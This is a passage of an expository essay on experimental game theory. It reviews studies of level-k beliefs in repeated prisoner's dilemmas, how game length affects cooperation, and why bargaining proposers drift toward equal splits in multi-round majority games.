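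For the subjects who fit both levels, Gill and Rosokha lower the tolerance until each subject's beliefs fit only one. Under this wider classification, 41.6 percent of all subjects are at level 1 and 27.7 percent at level 2 in the first supergame. In the last supergame, 28.9 percent are at level 1 and 37.1 percent at level 2. Gill and Rosokha don't look for higher levels because they consider it implausible that subjects would carry the calculation further with ten strategies to consider.

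Subjects who put 10 percent on every strategy did not necessarily believe that others choose at random. They may have had no idea what others would do, or they may have wanted the safest answer. The payment started at 400 points and fell with each error, and 10 percent on every strategy guaranteed 220 points whatever the other player chose. Payments of this kind reward honest answers only from people who are indifferent to risk, as Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) knew when they chose a different rule for their own experiment in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Some subjects at level 1 may therefore be cautious or puzzled people who happened to choose a sensible strategy.

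### What the levels believed and chose

Three of the ten strategies defect in the first round. For the first supergame and the wider classification, the table shows how likely each group thought it was to meet one of these three, and how many of its members chose one.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: belief** | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| **Level 1: choice** | 76% | 32% | 2% |
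| **Level 2: belief** | 72% | 46% | 14% |
| **Level 2: choice** | 99% | 53% | 0% |
| **Neither: belief** | 38% | 39% | 49% |
| **Neither: choice** | 33% | 76% | 73% |

Level-2 subjects seem to have anticipated how level-1 subjects would respond to the payoffs. Their beliefs moved from 72 percent to 14 percent as cooperation became more valuable, while level-1 beliefs hardly moved, as the definition requires. The effect of a higher level on cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs. Higher-level players defect more than level-1 players when cooperation has little value, and cooperate about as much when it is very valuable.

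The match with the theory is looser than the table suggests. When mutual cooperation earned 48 points, the best reply to an opponent choosing at random from the list was the lenient grim trigger. A player certain of facing that strategy should open with a defection, which does not trigger punishment, and then cooperate. This earns 194 points on average, compared with 192 for cooperating throughout. None of the level-2 subjects in this treatment opened with a defection, but they still count as level 2 because the tolerance is wide enough to include them.

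About a third of subjects fit neither level, and they defected more when cooperation paid more, which runs against their incentives. Gill and Rosokha read this as a sign that some of them were strategically unsophisticated, but part of the pattern results from how subjects were sorted. Most defectors fit a level when cooperation paid 32, which left the cooperators unclassified, and the reverse happened when it paid 48. The design cannot show how the unclassified subjects reasoned. Some may have imitated others, aimed for the highest joint payoff, or looked for an equilibrium.

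### Ability and experience

Before the experiment, subjects took an 11-item test in which they completed visual patterns. Among those who fitted exactly one level, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of being level 2 instead of level 1 that was 9 percentage points higher (p = 0.002). The chance was 22 points higher in the last supergame than in the first (p < 0.001). These differences fall to about 5 and 14 points when Gill and Rosokha sort every subject into one level or the other.

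Test scores did not predict how much subjects cooperated, which makes sense if level-2 players defect more under only some payoffs. Proto and colleagues, by contrast, found that more able subjects cooperate more because they make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. In this experiment the computer carried out the strategies, so ability could affect cooperation only through subjects' beliefs and their choice of strategy.

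The effect of experience is harder to interpret. By the last supergame, subjects had seen 24 opponents play. Where mutual cooperation paid 32, many of those opponents had defected throughout, so a subject who expected the next opponent to play like the earlier ones would hold level-2 beliefs without having reasoned about anyone. The 2024 paper found that beliefs became more accurate over the session, which is consistent with such learning. Experience is less likely to explain the link with test scores, which was about as strong in the first supergame as in the last.

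### Extra weight on the simplest strategies

Gill and Rosokha also sorted the stated beliefs into clusters with an algorithm that picks one subject's answer to represent each cluster. In the first supergame, 187 subjects belonged to clusters with nearly even beliefs. Many of the others leaned towards strategies that ignore the other player:

- 53 subjects were in three clusters whose representative put between 50 and 91 percent on always defect.
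- 16 were in three clusters whose representative put between 55 and 90 percent on always cooperate.
- 37 were in three clusters that put extra weight on both and spread the rest thinly. In one of these, the representative put 32 percent on always defect, 31 percent on always cooperate and 5 percent or less on each of the others.

The third pattern most strongly supports the claim that simple strategies become focal. Someone who expects both defectors and cooperators, but few conditional strategies in between, seems to be drawn to what the two have in common rather than simply being pessimistic or optimistic. Each strategy has one state and takes one short sentence to describe. Gill and Rosokha therefore suggest that some initial beliefs favour strategies with no memory. The number of states alone doesn't explain which strategies stand out, though, because choosing at random, the other one-state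 strategy, attracted almost no extra weight.

A strategy can stand out in this way without being a focal equilibrium. A player who expects the other to always cooperate gains by defecting, so always cooperating is not an equilibrium. Always defecting, by contrast, is the simplest equilibrium, and more subjects came to expect it with experience. By the last supergame, the clusters that put at least half the weight on always defect had grown to 75 subjects, while those that put at least half on always cooperate had shrunk to eight. Only one sizeable cluster, with ten subjects, still put extra weight on both.

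The list gave subjects all ten strategies, so they did not have to think of any themselves. Someone who would never have thought of two-tits-for-tat could assign it a 10 percent probability because it was listed. In ordinary play, beliefs might concentrate even more on simple strategies, or on simple strategies that are not on the list. The list also omits plans that cooperate for a few rounds and then defect, which many of Duffy and colleagues' subjects used against a computer.

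### Working back from beliefs about the next move

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel let 302 subjects play round by round instead of using the list. After four supergames, they also began asking subjects in each round how likely the other player was to cooperate. One group played supergames of exactly eight rounds. The other group had a 7/8 chance of another round after each one, so its supergames also lasted eight rounds on average.

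A few such answers can reveal beliefs about whole strategies. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will always defect, always cooperate or play grim trigger. Before round one, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he will cooperate, so she must put 40 percent on always defect. She then defects while he cooperates, and now thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that he will cooperate again. Of the two strategies still possible, only always cooperate would do that. She must therefore have started with 6 percent (10 percent of 60) on always cooperate and 54 percent on grim trigger. One subject rarely sees enough different histories for this, so Aoyagi and colleagues grouped subjects by the strategy they seemed to be using and estimated beliefs for each group. This step still requires a list of strategies, but only the researchers use it.

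According to the 2022 working-paper version, the beliefs of some groups in the eight-round game look like adjacent levels in a level-k model. T8 is grim trigger with a defection in round eight whatever happens, and T7 and T6 are the versions that start defecting in rounds seven and six. As automata, T8, T7 and T6 need eight, seven and six states. Subjects who used T6 put a 99 percent probability on their opponent using T7, to which T6 is the best reply. Those who used T7 put 39 percent on T8 but 43 percent on T7, and those who used T8 put half on T8 and none on T7.

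The weight on one's own strategy departs from level-k, in which nobody expects to meet a player of their own level. Subjects who always defected fit level-k even less well, because they put 75 percent on T7, against which always defecting earns 336 points and T6 earns 396.

In the game with no known end, subjects also tended to expect others to resemble themselves. Those who always defected expected everyone else to do the same, and those who always cooperated assigned 80 percent probability to always cooperate, though the 80 percent figure comes from only about seven people. This offers another explanation for the clusters in Gill and Rosokha's data. People may expect others to use one-state strategies because they are thinking of using one themselves, not because such strategies are simple.

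Aoyagi and colleagues, in their *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, built a hierarchy with levels 0 to 2 to see whether it could produce behaviour like this. Their level-0 players either use grim trigger or act at random in every round. Without grim trigger at level 0, always defecting would be the only best reply for level-1 players. In the version where the random players never cooperate, about 19 percent of level-0 players must use grim trigger for a level-1 player to prefer it to always defecting.

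Levels 1 and 2 then play grim trigger when the end is unknown. When it is known, level 1 plays T8 and level 2 plays T7. With suitable shares of each level, the model reproduces two errors in the subjects' beliefs. Subjects were too pessimistic in the early rounds of the game with no known end and too optimistic late in the eight-round game. Aoyagi and colleagues chose the shares to illustrate the model and did not estimate them, so the fit shows only that a hierarchy could explain the errors.

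They also used the model to predict how pairs of people play when each pair acts as one player, assuming that a pair reasons as deeply as its more sophisticated member. If half of all individuals are level 0, 30 percent level 1 and 20 percent level 2, then a quarter of pairs are level 0 and 36 percent are level 2. Pairs should therefore cooperate more than individuals when the end of the game is unknown. When it is known, pairs should cooperate more in the early rounds and less in the last two. These predictions are consistent with two experiments on experienced players, by John Kagel and Peter McGee in 2016 and by David Cooper and Kagel in 2023.

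## What people do as a game gets longer

Finite automata and level-k models both give reason to expect more cooperation in a longer repeated prisoner's dilemma. An automaton needs more states to count to the last round, and a level-k player needs more steps of reasoning to work back from the last round to defection in earlier ones. These explanations are hard to test because adding rounds usually changes how much players can gain as well as how much they have to think about.

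### Longer dilemmas

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 supergames with changing partners. Every supergame lasted four rounds for some groups and eight for others. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. A lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22 in an easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in a difficult version. Backward induction prescribes constant defection in all four combinations of length and payoffs.

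Extra rounds make cooperation more valuable because players have more chances to earn 51 instead of 39, while a player who stops cooperating after a defection still risks exploitation only once. Both effects influence Ann's threshold for cooperating, which is how likely Bob must be to play grim trigger before she does better by playing it than by always defecting. In the easy four-round game, grim trigger earns her 24 more than always defecting if Bob plays it too (204 instead of 63 + 3 × 39 = 180) and 17 less if he always defects, so the threshold is 17/41, or 41 percent. In the difficult eight-round game, the gain is 48 and the loss is 34, so the threshold is the same, although backward induction takes twice as many steps.

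| Game | Chance of grim trigger needed | Cooperation in round one, supergames 1–15 | Supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, four rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| **Easy, four rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| **Difficult, eight rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| **Easy, eight rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% |

With the payoffs held fixed, the longer game always produced more cooperation. But the two games with the same threshold produced about the same amount, even though one was twice as long. The 12-point gap between them in later supergames was not statistically significant, though with only three sessions for each game, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of length. Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. Each extra round was associated with about 3 points more cooperation in round one, but only about 1 point after controlling for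 the threshold. Most of the apparent effect of length therefore seems to come from the payoffs.

Length did matter for how cooperation broke down. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience they settled on threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round or until someone defected earlier, and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play fitting such a strategy rose from 57 to 89 percent. Among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten supergames. Learning to use a threshold raises cooperation in early rounds, while lowering the threshold reduces it in late ones. Earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner because they averaged over both changes.

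Both families of models can accommodate this drift, because moving the threshold one round earlier is the best reply to the old threshold and requires one fewer state. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated play with much more experience. In the easy eight-round game, round-one cooperation could stay above 80 percent for a very long time. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

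### Bargaining over a shrinking prize

A bargaining game can have more rounds without having more money to divide. Suppose Ann offers Bob a share of $5. If he refuses, the prize shrinks to $2 and he makes the offer. If that is the last round, Bob can refuse Ann's offer and claim the whole $2, so she should offer him $2. Now add a third round in which Ann makes the offer and the prize is 80 cents. Bob would have to give her 80 cents in round two and would keep $1.20, so she should offer him only $1.20 in round one.

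In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton compared a one-round game of this kind with a two-round game. According to Agranov and colleagues, the division was less equal in the two-round game, where first movers behaved as game theory predicts. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, reproduced the two-round result and then tested longer games. In games of every length, first players consistently offered the value of the second-round prize, which would be $2 in both versions of the example. These offers match the theory in the two-round game but not in the longer ones. A player who looks one round ahead and assumes that the next proposer can claim everything would make the same offers.

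Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which amounts subjects looked at on the screen during a three-round game. The equilibrium offer was $1.25 and an equal split was $2.50. Subjects did not look at the amounts in the order that backward induction requires, which suggests that they thought only a limited number of rounds ahead.

| Who received the offer | Average offer |
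|---|---|
| **Another subject** | $2.11 |
| **A computer known to play the equilibrium strategy** | $1.84 |
| **The same kind of computer, after lessons in backward induction** | $1.22 |

Replacing the human opponent with a computer removes any wish to be fair and any doubt about what the opponent will accept, but it closed less than a third of the gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer. The lessons closed the rest, so most of the gap came from subjects not working out the game. The lessons didn't make the equilibrium plan easier to carry out, which counts against a limit on states as the explanation. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, Johnson and colleagues found offers about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. That makes sense if people who have worked out the answer don't expect others to know it.

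A game's length also matters less than how easily players can see who has the advantage. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, compares two sets of experiments in which players could keep making offers without limit. In one set, each player paid a fixed amount for every round of delay. With experience, a player who paid 0.1 shekels a round against an opponent's 2.5 got roughly the extreme share that theory predicts. In the other set, delay reduced the prize by a different percentage for each player. In theory, the first mover should have received 91 percent of the prize when more patient than the opponent and 18 percent when less patient, but the actual offers ranked the two situations in the opposite order. The number of rounds and the rules for making offers were the same in both sets. Players can read a difference in fixed costs straight from the instructions, but they have to calculate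 the share that two percentages imply.

### Three players and a fixed prize

Agranov and colleagues lengthened a game while keeping both the prize and the equilibrium almost unchanged. Their starting point is the three-round example in which Alice proposes first and takes the whole dollar. The default payoffs of 10, 20 and 30 cents hardly matter to this result. Suppose Alice's default is 20 and Bob's is 10:

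1. In round three, Carol buys Bob's vote for 10 cents and Alice gets nothing.
2. In round two, Alice therefore accepts nothing, so Bob takes the dollar.
3. In round one, Carol expects nothing from waiting, so she lets Alice take the dollar.

Carol is always the weak partner, the one who should accept less, except when the defaults are 50 cents each for Alice and Bob and nothing for Carol. Because she is strong in round three, Bob will leave her out, and this makes her weak in round one.

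The experiment used games of one, two and three rounds, with defaults set so that each shorter game represents a longer one whose last rounds the players have already solved. In the three-round game, all defaults were zero, and players always knew who would propose next. The last proposer can take everything, so anyone who will not propose next should accept an offer of zero. In the two-round game, Alice proposed first and Bob second. Carol's default was 90 percent of the prize, roughly what she would get as third proposer, and the others' defaults were 5 percent. In the one-round game, Bob's default was 90 percent and the others' were 5 percent. The first proposer should keep 95 percent in the one-round game and everything in the other two.

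At the University of California, Irvine (UCI), 57 students played the one-round game and then the two-round game, and 42 others played the three-round game. At Caltech, whose students score much higher on mathematics tests, 33 played the one-round and two-round games and 39 played the three-round game. Each student played 15 or 20 times in changing groups. The table uses data from the second half of each session, and its three-round figures are for games in which someone else was to make the second proposal.

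| | Caltech: 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | UCI: 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average share proposers asked for in offers to the weak partner alone** | 77% | 69% | 53% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| **Offers to a single partner that went to the weak one** | 100% | 88% | 75% | 99% | 35% | 54% |
| **First proposals with equal shares for everyone included** | 15% | 25% | 60% | 14% | 51% | 83% |

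In the one-round game, where the weak partner was easy to identify, nearly every proposer who shared with only one partner chose the weak one and kept most of the prize. When there was a second round, about two-thirds of UCI students' offers to a single partner went to the wrong one, Bob. His low default made it look as if he would accept little, but he was about to propose and should have demanded more. In the three-round game, UCI students chose between the two partners almost at random. Caltech students made the same mistakes less often and moved towards equal splits more slowly.

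In the three-round game at UCI, Agranov and colleagues also varied what players knew about the next proposer. In equilibrium, the first proposer keeps everything if players know who comes next and 67 percent if they know nothing, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model. In accepted offers, first proposers kept an average of 43 percent when players knew who came next and 41 percent when they knew nothing. Adding rounds did change behaviour, although it hardly changed the equilibrium.

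### Why half becomes a good offer

Proposers who offered half may have given up on analyzing the game, but they lost little by doing so. Agranov and colleagues estimated how each responder's vote depended on their own share, the inequality of the division and whether they were the strong partner. Their estimates imply the chances that the weak partner accepts 30 percent when the proposer keeps 70 and the third player gets nothing.

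| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caltech** | 89% | 75% | 22% |
| **UCI** | 92% | 42% | 4% |

An offer that was very likely to pass in the one-round game at UCI was very unlikely to pass in the three-round game. Given how people voted, the most profitable proposal at Caltech gave the proposer 76 percent of the prize in the one-round game, 69 percent in the two-round game and 53 percent in the three-round game. At UCI the figures were 73, 59 and 51 percent. Proposers asked for close to these shares in their offers to the weak partner.

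Much of the change therefore comes from how people vote. In the one-round game, inequality had no detectable effect on votes, and strong partners were much harder to win over than weak ones. In the three-round game at UCI, voters punished inequality heavily, and whether they were strong or weak made no difference. Agranov and colleagues conclude that these voters turn to fairness when they can't tell how strong they are, rather than having a fixed taste for it.

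Voters who refused 30 percent in the three-round game weren't obviously making a mistake, either. After a rejection, the first proposer ended up with about 26 or 27 percent on average. That left up to 74 percent for the other two, an average of up to 37 percent each, though the next proposer may have taken a larger share. Once most people vote this way, a weak partner loses money by accepting a small share.

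A proposer who has never seen these votes might still arrive at half. Suppose again that the proposer thinks a partner's minimum share is equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole prize. Agranov and colleagues' model also includes d, the share that the proposer expects if the offer fails, so an offer of x to one partner is worth

x(1 − x) + (1 − x)d,

which is highest at x = (1 − d)/2. A proposer who expects nothing after a rejection offers half. One who expects 20 percent offers 40 and keeps 60.

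Dividing the same money between both responders does worse than offering it all to one, because the proposer needs only one of them and wastes money whenever both would have accepted. If their minimum shares are independent, offering everyone a third succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 and gives the proposer an expected 0.185 of the prize, against 0.25 for offering half to one person. The difference shrinks if the proposer knows that one responder is weak but not which. If the two minimum shares always add up to the whole prize, for example, offering a quarter to each is as good as offering half to one, and equal thirds are worth 0.222. A slight preference for fairness could then lead the proposer to include everyone, as 36 percent of first proposals in the three-round game at UCI did with equal thirds.

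The model explains the pull towards half only if proposers neglect what follows a rejection. If they had expected the 26 or 27 percent that they actually got, they should have tried to keep about 63 percent, but they asked for 51 to 53 percent. Either they ignored the later rounds, or they expected voters to dislike inequality. The votes show that voters do dislike it, but the model leaves this out. The argument for a single partner also depends on having three players. With five players, if voters' minimum acceptable shares are independent, a proposer can do better by offering 22 percent to each of three others than by splitting the prize equally with two.

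### States, levels and equal shares

The number of states a strategy needs gives no reason for behaviour to change between one round and three. In the three-round game, a player can follow the equilibrium by asking for everything when proposing and voting yes unless they propose next. The screen shows who proposes next, so this rule needs only one state, as does every plan for the one-round game. Equal division also needs one state, so a dislike of extra states gives a player no reason to choose it over exploitation.

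Level-k does predict that longer games are harder. Suppose level-0 players toss a coin when they vote and propose random divisions. A level-1 Alice then asks for everything in every game, because her offer has no effect on the votes. In the one-round game, a level-2 Alice offers Carol 5 percent, which is the equilibrium. In the two-round game it takes level 4:

- A level-1 Carol expects Bob's random proposal to fail three times in four, which would bring her the 90 percent default. She wants about 76 percent, so a level-2 Alice keeps 24.
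- A level-2 Carol expects Bob to ask for everything and be refused. She wants 90 percent, so a level-3 Alice keeps 10.
- A level-3 Carol sees that Bob would buy Alice's vote for 5 percent and leave her with nothing. A level-4 Alice therefore keeps everything.

By the same kind of calculation, the three-round game requires level 5. The model correctly predicts that people play further from equilibrium in longer games, but it doesn't correctly predict what they do instead. No level offers an equal split in the two-round game. Levels 2 and 3 pay Carol a large amount, whereas most UCI proposers who chose one partner shared with Bob.

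A different level 0 fits better. If level-0 voters draw a minimum acceptable share at random instead of tossing a coin, a level-1 proposer who ignores later rounds offers half, as in Agranov and colleagues' model. But that proposer would do nearly the same in the one-round game, keeping 52.5 percent with a default of 5, whereas actual proposers asked weak partners to let them keep 70 or 77. To fit the data, people must then reason at about level 2 in the one-round game and drop to level 1 in the three-round game. Alaoui and Penta's account allows this, since each step of reasoning takes more effort in a harder game. But nobody measured that effort here, and the level-0 assumption was chosen after the equal splits were known.

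If shallow reasoning is the problem, repetition should help. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*, which sets out Ho and Su's model, reports that the model captures failures of backward induction in centipede games and two bargaining experiments, and that the model's players always reach backward induction after enough repetition. In the three-round majority game, players still usually proposed equal splits in the second half of 20-game sessions. If learning is as slow there as in the eight-round dilemma, where the first defection moved by one round over ten supergames, 20 games would be too few to show it. Learning might also stall because proposers who offer half usually succeed and those who ask for more usually fail, so both learn to offer half.

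Equal division is a simple rule. An automaton can follow it with one state, and it takes one short sentence to state, requires no forecast of later play, and stays the same however many rounds the game has. Zwick and Mak write that "No theory is needed" to work out an equal split. They report Binmore and colleagues' view that people facing a new problem choose equal division as an obvious compromise and drop it once they understand where the advantage lies. In a later experiment by Binmore and colleagues, subjects first played against computers programmed to settle on one of several divisions, only some of them equal. They played the same way when first matched with each other, then moved gradually to an equilibrium, so people can also start from conventions other than equal division.

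Because the rule is simple in every sense, its spread could reflect saving states, shallow reasoning, hedging against others' mistakes, or falling back on a shared convention. A fixed preference for equality fits less well, since it should have appeared in the one-round game. The three-round game also differed from the shorter ones in its defaults, which were all zero. An equal split may seem more natural when all three players have the same default than when one has a default of 90 percent. At Caltech, most of the rise in equal splits came between the two-round and three-round games, when the defaults also changed. At UCI, equal splits rose from 14 to 51 percent between the one-round and two-round games, which had the same set of defaults, so the change in defaults can't explain the whole rise.

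Johnson and colleagues' method would narrow the possible explanations. If Alice faced two computers that she knew would vote as the equilibrium prescribes, she would have no reason to hedge or follow a convention. Any equal splits that remained would show how far she had failed to work the game out, and teaching her backward induction should then remove them.
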